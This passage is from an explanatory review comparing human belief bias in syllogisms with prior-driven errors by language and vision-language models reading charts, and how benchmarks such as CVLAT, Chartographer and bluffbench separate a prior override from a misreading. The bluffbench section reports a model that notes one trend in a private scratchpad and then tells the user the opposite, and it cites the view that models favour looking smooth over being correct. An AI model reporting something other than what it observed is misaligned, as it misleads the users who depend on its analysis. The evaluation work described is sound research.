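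One explanation of the interaction is that people accept conclusions they agree with unchecked and examine the logic only when they disagree. There was little support for this in the thinking-aloud records, because students who considered the premises still followed belief more often on the invalid arguments. Evans and colleagues preferred two other explanations. An invalid conclusion can still be compatible with the premises, so people may feel free to judge it by what they believe. The materials may also have been unbalanced, since raters placed the believable conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle.

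### Worse reasoning, or a lower threshold for saying yes?

For decades most theories assumed that people reason less well when a conclusion is believable. In 2010 Chad Dubé, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that people reason equally well whether or not a conclusion is believable, but need less convincing to accept a believable one. The dispute depends on how researchers separate the quality of people's reasoning from their willingness to accept a conclusion. They usually do this with signal detection theory, which is also used to study memory and perception.

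The theory supposes that each argument gives the reasoner some impression of its strength. Valid arguments feel stronger on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The reasoner says "valid" whenever an impression exceeds a threshold, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations, and reflects how well the person can tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give formulas that need only two numbers. These are the hit rate *H*, the share of valid arguments accepted, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of invalid arguments accepted. If both groups of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, and zero is the average for invalid arguments, then

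sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *τ* = −*z*(*F*)

Here *z* turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0 because half the curve lies below its centre, and *z*(0.69) is about 0.5. Suppose a person gives these answers:

| Conclusions | *H* | *F* | *H* − *F* | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *τ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 93% | 69% | 24 points | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 | −0.5 |
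| Unbelievable | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 | 0.5 |

This person's sensitivity is the same for believable and unbelievable conclusions, and only the criterion differs. Yet the person seems to reason better about unbelievable conclusions, because the gap between the percentages of valid and invalid arguments accepted is 38 points instead of 24. The gaps differ because bell curves thin out towards their ends. Once a person accepts nearly every valid argument, lowering the threshold further can add few hits but many false alarms. An interaction like the one Evans and colleagues found can therefore appear without any change in the quality of reasoning.

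To test this, Dubé and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer. Each level of confidence acts as a separate threshold, so one person's answers give several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. If belief moves only the threshold, the pairs for believable and unbelievable conclusions should lie on a single curve, and they did. A 2011 reply objected that the curve is a straight line when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they had in most earlier studies, and that an older model fitted the data well.

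Trippas and colleagues then reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, allowing for differences between people and between syllogisms. Sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the uncertainty ranges around the two figures overlapped almost completely. This is good evidence that a conclusion's believability has no general effect on people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments.

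A change of threshold alone, however, would not produce the 1983 results. Applied to the percentages that Evans and colleagues reported, the simple formula gives a sensitivity of 0 for believable conclusions and 1.3 for unbelievable ones in the first experiment, 0.7 and 1.4 in the second, and 0.9 and 1.6 in the third. The first pair rests on only 24 answers of each kind, and all three pairs come from answers pooled across people and problems, which Trippas and colleagues show can distort this sort of analysis.

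Belief may well affect reasoning under some conditions. *The neural correlates of belief bias*, a commentary on the dispute, notes that an earlier study found differences in accuracy when people had high cognitive ability, complex syllogisms and unlimited time. Presentation also mattered in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, where people chose the valid argument from a pair, so a general readiness to say "valid" couldn't help them. Belief had no effect when both arguments were in full view, but people judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately when they could see only one set of premises at a time.

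Even a pure shift in the answers has two possible causes. The person may demand less of an argument with a believable conclusion, or the argument may seem stronger to them. Trippas and colleagues point out that the usual experiment can't distinguish these causes, because lowering the threshold and moving both bell curves up by the same amount produce identical answers. Later experiments gave believable and unbelievable conclusions to separate groups, and the results supported a change of threshold. The scatterplot study left a similar question open, since a belief could change how strong a correlation looks or which number a person is willing to report.

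### Language models on the same problems

By 2024 researchers had found that language models given syllogisms as text also showed belief bias, tending to favour plausible conclusions whether or not they were valid. The bias had almost disappeared in the best models of 2025.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms that cover all 64 combinations of premises, with terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". They tested Qwen and Gemma models both with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The table shows their accuracy figures for two Qwen models, converted into acceptance rates for comparison with people.

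| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, first 1983 experiment | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| People, third 1983 experiment | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | 100% | 61% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 99% | 93% | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | 97% | 61% | 9% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B, step by step | 95% | 93% | 1% | 0% |

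The models lean towards believable conclusions, as people do, but they make different errors. People are most easily misled into accepting believable conclusions that don't follow. Qwen3-14B rarely does that, even when it answers immediately, and mainly errs by rejecting unbelievable conclusions that do follow. Its sensitivity, from the formula above, is about 3.3 for believable conclusions and 2.2 for unbelievable ones, whereas in the 1983 data sensitivity was higher for unbelievable conclusions. Believability therefore affects the model's sensitivity as well as its threshold for accepting a conclusion, and the model doesn't reproduce the human interaction between believability and validity.

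Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the effect as the average drop in accuracy when believability and validity conflict. Reasoning step by step reduced this drop from 21 percentage points to about 1 for Qwen3-14B, and from 35 to 10 for Qwen2.5-32B.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared accuracy when logic and belief agreed with accuracy when they disagreed. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open GPT-OSS-20B, had gaps of less than 2 points, while the small Llama 3.2 3B had a gap of 47 points. People in the three 1983 experiments had gaps of 65, 39 and 54 points, although the problems were different.

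That last figure is probably misleading. Half the syllogisms used nonsense words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted their conclusions as unbelievable. The set therefore contained 64 invalid arguments with conclusions labelled unbelievable, but only 20 with believable ones. A model that always answered "incorrect" would be right on 78% of the items where logic and belief agreed and 26% of those where they disagreed, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. Its score mostly reflects how rarely it answered "correct", whatever the conclusion. The small gaps of the best models are much safer to interpret, because those models got almost everything right.

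Smaller models still had the problem in 2026. The SemEval-2026 Task 11 competition scored systems on both accuracy and freedom from belief bias. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the competition's 960 syllogisms were balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability, which avoids the difficulty with the "blargs". *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, reasoned poorly on its own and was strongly influenced by content. The system did better when the model only translated each argument into logical notation and a separate program, a theorem prover, checked whether the conclusion followed. The prover works only with symbols, so the believability of a conclusion can't affect its check.

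### How far the comparison goes

The closest parallel between people and models is the effect of labels. People estimated correlations more accurately when the axes read "X" and "Y", and the models Posit tested described most plots correctly when the columns had meaningless names. The plots were readable in both cases, but familiar labels made the answers worse. Both people and models also did better on syllogisms when they worked from the evidence to the conclusion.

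Models have made much larger errors on plots than people have. Beliefs moved people's estimates for a loose cloud of points by about 0.1, while the leading models of 2025 reported clear trends backwards. No study has given people and models the same reversed famous datasets under the same conditions, so differences between the tests may explain part of the gap. A person who glanced at the reversed `mtcars` plot after years of seeing the original might also get it wrong. But the scatterplot study gives no reason to treat a reversed description as ordinary human bias.

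Success with arguments also doesn't carry over to plots. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 99% of Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms correctly, with a bias of 1.4 points, yet it nearly always failed on the altered famous datasets. This may be partly because the syllogism prompt included an instruction to decide whether a conclusion followed from the premises, whereas the plotting request didn't mention that the data might be unusual. The form of the evidence probably matters too. Premises are short sentences that a model can copy into its reasoning and check one by one, but it must extract a trend from an image before it can reason about the trend. That would also explain why step-by-step reasoning removed most of the bias in syllogisms but helped little when models counted altered body parts.

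Similar errors can also have different causes. Researchers explain human belief bias by what people attend to, how they understand necessity and how much conviction they require. Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the numbers a language model computes while answering. They found that "valid" and "plausible" corresponded to similar directions in those numbers, and that adding the "plausible" direction could make a model change its verdict on validity. Models in which the two directions were more alike also showed more belief bias. This is direct evidence about the cause of belief bias in language models reading text, but it doesn't establish that people confuse the two ideas in the same way, or that a vision-language model does so when it describes a plot.

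## How can a prior override be told from a misreading?

A wrong answer on a conflict item may be a prior override or a misreading, and a right answer on an ordinary chart may come from memory. To find out which happened, researchers need to ask the same model other versions of the question that each rule out one explanation.

Lee and colleagues judge each answer against both the chart and the facts, which gives four combinations. The table shows them for the planets question, on an accurate bubble chart and on the one with Mars and Jupiter swapped.

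| | Answer matches the facts | Answer contradicts the facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer matches the chart** | "Jupiter" on the accurate chart: the model read the bubbles, recalled the fact or guessed | "Mars" on the swapped chart: the model read the bubbles or guessed |
| **Answer contradicts the chart** | "Jupiter" on the swapped chart: the model preferred its knowledge, misread the bubbles or guessed | "Mars" on the accurate chart: the model misread the bubbles, had the fact wrong or guessed |

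If the model answers "Mars" on the swapped chart more often than it would by guessing, that is good evidence that it is reading the chart. "Jupiter" is ambiguous on both charts. On the accurate chart, the model may have read the answer or recalled it, and asking the question without the picture shows whether it could have recalled it. On the swapped chart, the model may have misread the bubbles or answered from prior knowledge, and relabelling them "Planet A" and "Planet B" shows whether it can read them when it has no relevant knowledge.

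### What VLAT and reVLAT leave open

Early studies of chart reading by models mostly borrowed tests designed for people, usually the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), which has 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 kinds of chart. Test-takers read values, compare quantities and identify trends. They can choose "Omit" when unsure, and the scoring deducts points for wrong answers to correct for guessing. People in the original study averaged 28.8 out of 53 after this deduction, or 65.5% correct without it.

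In *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests*, Pandey and Ottley (2025) gave VLAT to four models and told them to use only the information in the charts. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 67.9% right. A year later, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.7% right in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

Most VLAT charts show real data, such as oil prices in 2015. This hardly matters for people, because few remember what a barrel cost in a particular month. A model may have learned the price in training, and it may have learned VLAT's answers too, because the test has been public since 2017. Telling the model to use only the chart doesn't guarantee that it will. A VLAT score can therefore overstate how well a model reads charts.

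To remove this help, Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, redrew the VLAT charts with random values. They adjusted some by hand so that questions about trends still made sense, and made sure every correct answer differed from VLAT's. Later researchers call this version reVLAT. In early 2024, GPT-4 and Gemini both did worse on it than people had on VLAT.

GPT-4 and Gemini scored far below chance on some questions. On VLAT's original bar chart of Asian internet speeds, 98% of people found the fastest country. On the redrawn chart, GPT-4 never found it and Gemini found it 1% of the time, while random guessing would have found it 25% of the time. Something must have drawn both models to particular wrong answers, and an obvious possible cause is their knowledge of which countries have fast internet.

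But a score below chance doesn't prove a prior override. Both models also scored zero when asked for the height of the person who stood out most in a scatterplot of 85 men's heights and weights. The men were anonymous, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. Unless the models had memorised the answer from VLAT's own scatterplot, they were probably misreading the plot in the same way each time.

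Hong and colleagues also asked the questions without the charts. Adding the charts significantly improved GPT-4's accuracy for only 18 of 49 combinations of chart type and task, and Gemini's for 20. They concluded that the models answered mostly from prior knowledge. However, a model that can't read charts would also gain little from them. Their follow-up gives better evidence of interference from prior knowledge. When they replaced proper names with labels such as "City N" and "Product N", accuracy tended to rise, more for GPT-4 than for Gemini.

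Comparing total scores on the two tests is even less informative. In 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 80% on VLAT and 66% on reVLAT. It may have recalled answers on VLAT that were no longer correct on reVLAT. It may instead have read the random data correctly and then reported its prior, in which case reVLAT understates its chart-reading ability. Or the new charts may have been harder for it.

Altered charts can also be easier than the originals. In *Charts-of-Thought*, Das, Tarun and Mueller (2025) made a randomised version of VLAT and prompted models to copy each chart into a table before answering. After correction for guessing, Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 42.8 on the altered charts and 33.5 on the originals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same on both (49.4 and 50.2), which suggests that memorised answers contributed little to its result.

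GPT-4.5 repeated the published answers to nine of the original questions word for word. Das and colleagues took this as a sign of memorisation, although a model that picks the right option from a list will often repeat its wording anyway. GPT-4.5 scored slightly lower on the original charts (34.3) than on the altered ones (35.7), so if it had memorised those nine answers, comparing total scores would not have shown it.

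### How CVLAT separates the explanations

In June 2026 Lee and colleagues published CVLAT, the Counterfactual Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, in which every question is a conflict item. They started from VLAT and dropped the tasks that depend only on visual patterns, such as finding clusters, which left 48 questions. They then replaced the data with numbers on subjects models probably have knowledge of, such as national economies and natural phenomena, and altered the numbers to contradict that knowledge. Each question has one option that matches the chart, one that matches the facts, and "Omit". Questions with four or five options also include answers that match neither.

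The order of the options can influence a model's choice. Five options can appear in 120 orders, so each model answered every question 120 times. For questions with fewer options, Lee and colleagues repeated each order until they had 120 versions. Each of the 15 models therefore gave 5,760 answers, but to only 48 different questions.

Two controls use the same questions. The *anonymised chart* keeps the altered data but replaces the real names with neutral labels, which measures how well the model reads the chart when it has no relevant prior. The *question-only* control removes the chart, so the model has to answer from its own knowledge, which measures how often it knows the fact that the chart contradicts.

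A model that guesses will sometimes pick the chart's answer or the factual answer by luck. Lee and colleagues estimate how often this happens from how often the model picks the remaining options:

corrected score = max(0, *S* − *W* ÷ *D*)

Here *S* is the share of replies that give the answer being scored, *W* is the share that give one of the remaining options, and *D* is the number of remaining options. On the conflict chart, the remaining options exclude both the chart's answer and the factual answer, so *D* is 3 for a question with five options. Each control has only one target answer, so *D* is 4.

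Suppose a model answers one five-option question as follows.

| Version and answer scored | *S* | *W* ÷ *D* | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict chart, chart's answer | 50% | 15% ÷ 3 | *V* = 0.45 |
| Conflict chart, factual answer | 35% | 15% ÷ 3 | *F* = 0.30 |
| Anonymised chart, chart's answer | 90% | 10% ÷ 4 | *A* = 0.875 |
| No chart, factual answer | 80% | 20% ÷ 4 | *Q* = 0.75 |

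The Visualization Fidelity score (VF) compares how often the model follows the conflict chart with how well it reads the anonymised one. The Factual Alignment score (FA) compares how often it gives the factual answer with how often it knows that answer when there is no chart. The Visual-Factual Reliance Index (VFRI) combines the two:

VF = *V* ÷ *A* = 0.45 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 0.51

FA = *F* ÷ *Q* = 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40

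VFRI = (VF − FA) ÷ (VF + FA) ≈ 0.125

The published formulas also add one millionth to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. VFRI runs from −1, for a model that always favours the facts, to +1, for one that always favours the chart. Lee and colleagues calculate it for each question and then average the results, so it can't be worked out from a model's overall percentages.

VFRI measures which source a model favours on balance, so it can be positive even when the prior often overrides the chart. In this example it is slightly positive, meaning that the model favours the chart overall. But using real names cut the share of replies that followed the chart from 90% to 50%, so the prior probably overrode the chart in a large share of the replies.

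### What 15 models and 30 people did

The table shows seven of the models, with VFRI and its 95% confidence interval in the last column.

| Model | Chart's answer, anonymised chart | Chart's answer, conflict chart | Factual answer, conflict chart | Factual answer, no chart | VFRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 91% | 6% | 89% | +0.892 (0.77 to 0.98) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 79% | 14% | 83% | +0.669 (0.44 to 0.87) |
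| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 49% | 38% | 85% | +0.247 (−0.01 to 0.50) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46% | 33% | 47% | 63% | +0.048 (−0.27 to 0.36) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 60% | 28% | 54% | 63% | −0.358 (−0.61 to −0.10) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73% | 38% | 51% | 63% | −0.496 (−0.72 to −0.25) |
| Grok 4.20 | 36% | 17% | 58% | 58% | −0.594 (−0.78 to −0.37) |

The clearest evidence of prior override is the difference between the first two columns of percentages, because the charts differ only in their labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 3 points when the real names appeared, Opus 4.7 lost 12 and GPT-5.5 lost 26. Qwen3-VL-32B could read nearly three-quarters of the anonymised charts but gave the chart's answer only 38% of the time when it recognised the subject. Misreading alone can't explain a loss that large, because the model could read the same data when the names were hidden.

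Lee and colleagues describe the nine of 15 models with a positive VFRI as visualisation-oriented, but that label can be misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a VFRI of +0.120, yet real names cut its share of chart answers from 83% to 49%. This 34-point loss is almost the same as that of Qwen3-VL-32B, which has one of the most negative scores.

For six models, including GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5, the confidence interval includes zero, so the test doesn't establish which source they favour. Four models clearly favoured the chart, and five clearly favoured the facts. The intervals are wide because there are only 48 questions, and asking each one 120 times doesn't add new subjects.

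CVLAT also confirms that the drop from VLAT to reVLAT is a poor guide to prior override. Grok 4.20's score fell by only 0.2 points between those two tests, but its answers on CVLAT favoured the facts more strongly than any other model's. Qwen3-VL-8B had the largest drop, 14.4 points, but a VFRI close to zero.

Without a chart, the three Qwen models knew almost the same share of the facts. But when the chart contradicted the facts, the 8B model showed no clear preference between them, while the 32B and 235B models favoured the facts. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models differ in how much weight they give to prior knowledge, not in how much they have. The 32B model had a more negative score than the much larger 235B model, so the difference isn't a simple effect of size. The comparison is also limited because the intervals for the 8B and 235B models overlap, and because the researchers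 ran the 8B and 32B models as compressed copies on their own computers but used the 235B model through an online service.

Thirty people in the United States also answered the same 48 questions once each, without knowing that the data were false. They gave the chart's answer 61% of the time and the factual answer 13%. VFRI calculated from these answers alone was positive for every participant and averaged +0.64. The participants didn't see the anonymised charts or the questions without charts, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the models' scores.

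People gave the factual answer about as often as Opus 4.7 did and about twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were less accurate than either model because about a quarter of their responses were missing or matched neither the chart nor the facts. People in this test evidently misread charts or gave up fairly often but seldom let facts override the data. GPT-5.5 gave the chart's answer less often than people did, and it gave the factual answer three times as often.

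### Limits of CVLAT's scores

CVLAT requires a single-letter answer, so a model can't give a faithful report such as "the chart shows Mars as larger, but Jupiter is really the larger planet." The question "Which planet has the larger diameter?" can also refer to either the chart or the solar system, and the standard prompt doesn't specify which. Some factual answers may therefore come from models that read the chart correctly but thought the question was about the solar system. Das and colleagues avoided this in their basic prompt by asking for an answer "based only on the chart and not external knowledge." Lee and colleagues tried a similar instruction in a separate experiment, and its effect varied widely between models.

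The scores also come from models that did little or no reasoning before answering. Lee and colleagues used each model's lowest reasoning setting to make the results more repeatable. For GPT-5.5 and the Claude models, that meant no reasoning, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowest setting still allowed some, which may have contributed to its lead.

A model can read a chart much more accurately if it writes out what it sees before answering. On reVLAT, asking models to first describe what they saw and extract the values raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 66% to 88% and Grok 4.20's from 38% to 71%. Grok may therefore have read the anonymised CVLAT charts poorly partly because it had to answer immediately. An assistant that reasons at length about a plot could have a very different override rate.

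Dividing by chart-reading ability can produce misleading scores when that ability is low. Suppose a model's corrected score for the chart's answer is 0.02 on the anonymised chart and 0.10 on the conflict chart, a difference that could easily be noise. Its VF is then 0.10 ÷ 0.02 = 5. With an FA of 0.5, its VFRI for that question is 4.5 ÷ 5.5 ≈ +0.82, so the model appears to strongly prefer the chart even though it can barely read it. Grok 4.3 chose the chart's answer on only 17% of conflict items, yet its average VF is 1.07, which would imply that real names made it slightly better at reading charts.

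The correction for guessing also works unevenly on questions whose only options are "true", "false" and "Omit". Suppose a model ignores the chart and picks "true" or "false" at random. On the conflict chart, only "Omit" would lead to a deduction, so the model gets 0.5 for both the chart's answer and the factual one. On each control, the formula deducts for wrong answers, and the corrected score is 0.5 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25. VF and FA are then both 2, and VFRI is zero. Because a VFRI near zero can come from guessing as well as from an even balance between chart and knowledge, Lee and colleagues advise reading it together with the share of replies that match neither.

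### Changing the data and keeping the question

CVLAT covers only subjects with well-known facts. Chartographer (Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) alters existing charts, whether or not anyone would have expectations about them. Before any data changed, a language model compared each redrawn chart with the original and revised it up to five times, and human reviewers examined the difficult cases. The system then produced ten altered versions of each chart. The test covers 440 questions on 321 charts.

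Redrawing a chart can change its fonts, colours and sharpness, so Jiang and colleagues also redrew every chart with its original data. On ChartMuseum, the nine commercial models averaged 56.7% on the original charts, 57.1% on the redrawn ones and 44.7% on the altered ones, so redrawing doesn't account for the average drop. The researchers also checked all 142 ChartMuseum questions by hand and judged that all were still answerable and 138 were about as hard as before.

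Individual answers were much less stable than the averages. The 15 models gave 959 correct answers on the original ChartMuseum charts. On the redrawn charts with the same data, 215 of those answers (22%) became wrong, while almost as many wrong answers became right. When the data changed, models failed about 49% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Ordinary instability could therefore account for nearly half of those failures.

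Jiang and colleagues look at questions that a model answered correctly on the original chart but incorrectly on an altered version. They call the wrong answer *stale* if it repeats the original answer and *noisy* if it doesn't. ChartQA contains mostly conventional charts, and CharXiv contains figures from scientific papers.

| Charts and models | Correct | Noisy | Stale | Stale share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
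| ChartQA, commercial | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 7% |
| CharXiv, commercial | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% | 22% |
| ChartMuseum, commercial | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% | 22% |
| ChartMuseum, open | 41.0% | 43.2% | 15.8% | 27% |

Even on ChartMuseum, nearly four in five of the commercial models' errors were new wrong answers. On VLMBias, the test with five-legged animals and four-striped shoes, about nine errors in ten matched the expectation instead. Every image in that test has a familiar version, while models have no firm beliefs about the subjects of many ordinary charts. The commercial models also did much better on altered ChartMuseum charts when the answer was in printed text (79%) than when they had to judge it from the marks alone (46%). Much of the problem on ChartMuseum is probably difficulty in reading the charts.

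### Why a repeated answer isn't enough

Misreading and guessing can also produce stale answers, so not every stale answer is a prior override. One CharXiv question asks in which panel every bar of one kind is shorter than its partner, which requires checking each pair. Commercial models gave stale answers to 48% of its altered versions, although few people would have a prior about the answer.

Chance plays a part in these failures too. Jiang and colleagues ran five GPT models twice more on ChartMuseum. In 321 cases, a model had first answered the original correctly and at least one altered version wrongly. That pattern recurred in both later runs in 216 of these cases (67%), so a stale answer in a single run may not recur.

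A prior override can also produce an answer that isn't stale. For example, a model might correctly read tea as the top seller on a chart of a café's drink sales. When shown an altered version in which juice leads, it might then answer "coffee" because coffee usually sells best in cafés. Chartographer would count this prior override as noisy because the answer differs from the original one, "tea". If the model had answered "coffee" on the original chart, the analysis would have excluded the question, because it only includes questions the model first answered correctly.

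Some overrides can count as correct, because Jiang and colleagues include altered charts on which the right answer stays the same. If that were true of three of the ten altered versions, a model that ignored the chart and always repeated the original answer would get 30% correct, and the stale rate would understate how often it ignored the chart.

The models' explanations provide some further evidence. Jiang and colleagues had another model rate, from 0 to 100, how far each explanation of an altered chart reused specific claims about the original. Explanations for stale answers averaged between 86 and 89 for the three models tested, and those for noisy answers between 58 and 66. This fits the idea that models sometimes describe a chart they remember. But two explanations for the same answer will share claims anyway, so the comparison can't show where the claims came from. Jiang and colleagues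 say their categories describe what models answered, not why.

### What a sound test must contain

To apply the necessary controls to the altered `mtcars` car data, a tester could ask the same model about each of these versions, using the same prompt and reasoning setting.

| Version | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Reversed data, labelled horsepower and miles per gallon | How often the model gives the prior answer on a conflict item |
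| The same plot, labelled *x* and *y* | Whether the model can read the plot without a prior |
| The real names with no plot | Whether the model expects fuel economy to fall |
| True data with the real names, drawn by the same code | Whether the model can describe such a plot when nothing conflicts |
| The same rising points, labelled height and weight | Whether meaningful labels cause errors even when they agree with the plot |

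If the prior overrides the plot, the model should report a fall only when the labels concern cars, and a rise when the same points have neutral labels or represent height and weight. A model that can't read the plot should also make mistakes with the neutral labels. The neutral version is especially important for questions about direction, because a model that misreads a rise will usually report a fall, which is also the answer it would give from its prior. If the question asks for a number, the spread of wrong answers can also help tell the two apart.

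A tester who used both rising and falling plots under each set of labels could also measure sensitivity and criterion, as the syllogism studies did. If a model's expectations only bias it toward answering "falls", it should give that answer more often for both kinds of plot.

The controls work best when testers apply them to each item separately. A model's average score on anonymised charts may come mostly from easy items, while its factual answers come from hard items that it can't read. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) filters 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, item by item. It keeps only the pictures for which a model gives the displayed colour when asked what it sees and the usual colour when asked what is typical. This ensures that the model can recognise the displayed colour and knows the usual one.

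A chart test would need to adapt that filter. If testers kept only the conflict charts that a model describes correctly under their real names, they would throw out the overrides they wanted to find. The reading check should use the neutral version, and the knowledge check should use the question without a chart.

Researchers with access to a model's internal processing can also look for signs of misreading there. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, 2026) found that in ten open models, the internal trace of an object's altered colour was about equally strong whether the model reported that colour or the usual one.

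A tester also needs to know how often the model would have made the same errors anyway. Suppose a model passes both checks on 40 of 48 items. When those 40 are shown with their real names, it gives the prior answer on 10, an apparent override rate of 25%. The tester then repeats the neutral versions, and the model picks the option corresponding to the prior answer on 2 of the 40. Ordinary errors could then explain about 2 of the 10, so a better estimate is that the prior overrode the chart on about 8 of the 40 items, or 20%.

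## Do models fail to see the pattern, or see it and report another?

Both happen, but mostly in different models and with different kinds of pattern. The leading models of 2025 could read a reversed trend but still reported the familiar one. Those of mid-2026 usually report a reversal correctly but fail to report faint irregularities, probably because they can't detect them.

### Checking that the picture arrived

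bluffbench grew out of a debugging problem. Couch and Altman (2026), in *Agents for correct transparent and reproducible data analysis*, describe how they were building a data-analysis agent and wanted to confirm that its plots reached the model as images. An ordinary plot of `mtcars` would have been useless for this, because a model that received a corrupted file could still recite the usual trend. So they reversed the horsepower column. The agent reported the usual trend anyway, and they concluded that the image wasn't getting through. They reread the documentation and rearranged the request again and again, but the answer didn't change.

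Then they tried a plot the agent could have no expectations about. The code drew between three and ten points in a random colour. The agent ran it and correctly reported three cyan points. A blind guess would get the number right one time in eight and the colour even less often, so the images had been reaching the agent all along.

Naming a few coloured dots is easier than judging the trend in a cloud of points, so Altman and Couch also tested trends directly. Their baseline plots used columns called `x` and `y` and showed rising, falling and curved relationships. The model either wrote the plotting code, as in the main test, or received only the finished image.

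| Model | Correct after writing the code | Correct from the image alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |

The published Gemini percentages are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Altman and Couch later replaced that model's answers with Gemini 3 Pro's in the results file that accompanies the test, so the current file doesn't contain the answers behind those percentages.

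The models in the first round of testing were weaker, scoring between 67% and 85% on the baseline plots. Even so, a model that misreads a third of simple plots shouldn't get nine in ten of the reversed ones wrong. Older models could use scatterplots too. In *Does visualization help AI understand data?* (Li, Sun and Wattenberg, 2025), GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 both described synthetic datasets more accurately when given a scatterplot along with the raw numbers. Comparisons with a blank chart and a chart of mismatched data indicated that the models were using what the plot showed.

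### When the model gets the right answer in words

The models' success on the baseline plots doesn't rule out that the altered plots were hard to read. Altman and Couch had a second copy of the same model look at the altered plots. This copy couldn't see the conversation and was told to ignore the axis labels. It correctly described a negative relationship in the altered `diamonds` data. The program then passed this description to the main model in place of the image, but the main model reported that price rises with carat.

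This is the best evidence that misreading the plot didn't cause the error, because the main model had no image of it. The model was given a correct description in plain words and contradicted it. In other cases its response openly questioned the description, which is more defensible when a second-hand report conflicts with a very familiar table. With Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy on the altered famous datasets was still around 10% or lower under this method. Altman and Couch call the second copy's descriptions relatively accurate but give no score for them, so bad descriptions may have caused some of the failures.

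Couch and Altman also tried starting the model's reply with the correct answer. Claude models allow this technique, called prefilling, in which a developer writes the opening of a reply and the model continues it. In their example, the opening reported a strong positive association, but the model then started a new line and reported a strong negative one. Scores did rise with prefilling, but mostly because the grader gave credit for the prefilled words.

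In another attempt, the model had a private scratchpad before it replied. There it noted that the association was positive and that this was strange, but it then told the user that the association was negative. Of all the examples, this is the closest to a model seeing one pattern and reporting another, though Couch and Altman don't say how often it happened.

Repeated answers to the same plot can also help show whether a model sees the pattern. Couch and Altman show three replies from one model about invented Douglas fir data, in which height and circumference form a parabola. The replies are similar in length and tone, but only one describes the curve. The variable names suggest a steady rise, so a model that couldn't see the curve would have had little reason to mention one.

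Couch and Altman think that models prioritize the appearance of a smoothly progressing analysis over being correct. The failures are equally consistent with a more ordinary explanation, that the model has learned from so much text about cars and diamonds that one contrary sentence or picture doesn't outweigh it, and these experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Thirty points on a line

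The successor test, bluffbench2, uses much less obvious patterns. The model works as an agent in an R session and first makes a few unrelated plots and tables. The user's messages are short and come with automatic reminders like those that real coding tools insert. The user then asks for a plot of data that contains a plausible fault. A sensor may have stuck on one value, a bad join may have matched the wrong rows from two tables, or some measurements may be in different units.

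A model earns a full point if it mentions the fault when it first describes the plot. It earns half a point if it mentions the fault only after a follow-up question such as "what do you see in the plot?", and nothing if it never does. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 16%, and no OpenAI model scored above 10%.

The low scores can't be explained only by models noticing faults and not mentioning them until asked. Models got half a point for a fault they mentioned only after the follow-up, so a model that noticed every fault but mentioned each one only when asked would score 50%. A model that scored 16% named at most 32% of the faults, so the best models failed to mention at least two-thirds of them even when the user asked what was in the plot. However, the follow-up is an open question, so a model could notice an oddity and still answer with a summary of the overall trend.

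Whether models reported a fault clearly depended on its size. In the cholesterol plot, for example, some values were filled in by formula and lie exactly on a straight line. An earlier version had about fifty such points, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently pointed them out. The current version has about thirty. Posit concludes from changes like this that the models can't see the fainter faults, rather than seeing them and not reporting them.

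That is probably right for most of the failures, but the comparison isn't conclusive, because fifty aligned points are both easier to see than thirty and more worth mentioning. The 16% figure also isn't an estimate of how many faults an agent would miss in ordinary work, because Posit deliberately made the faults subtle.

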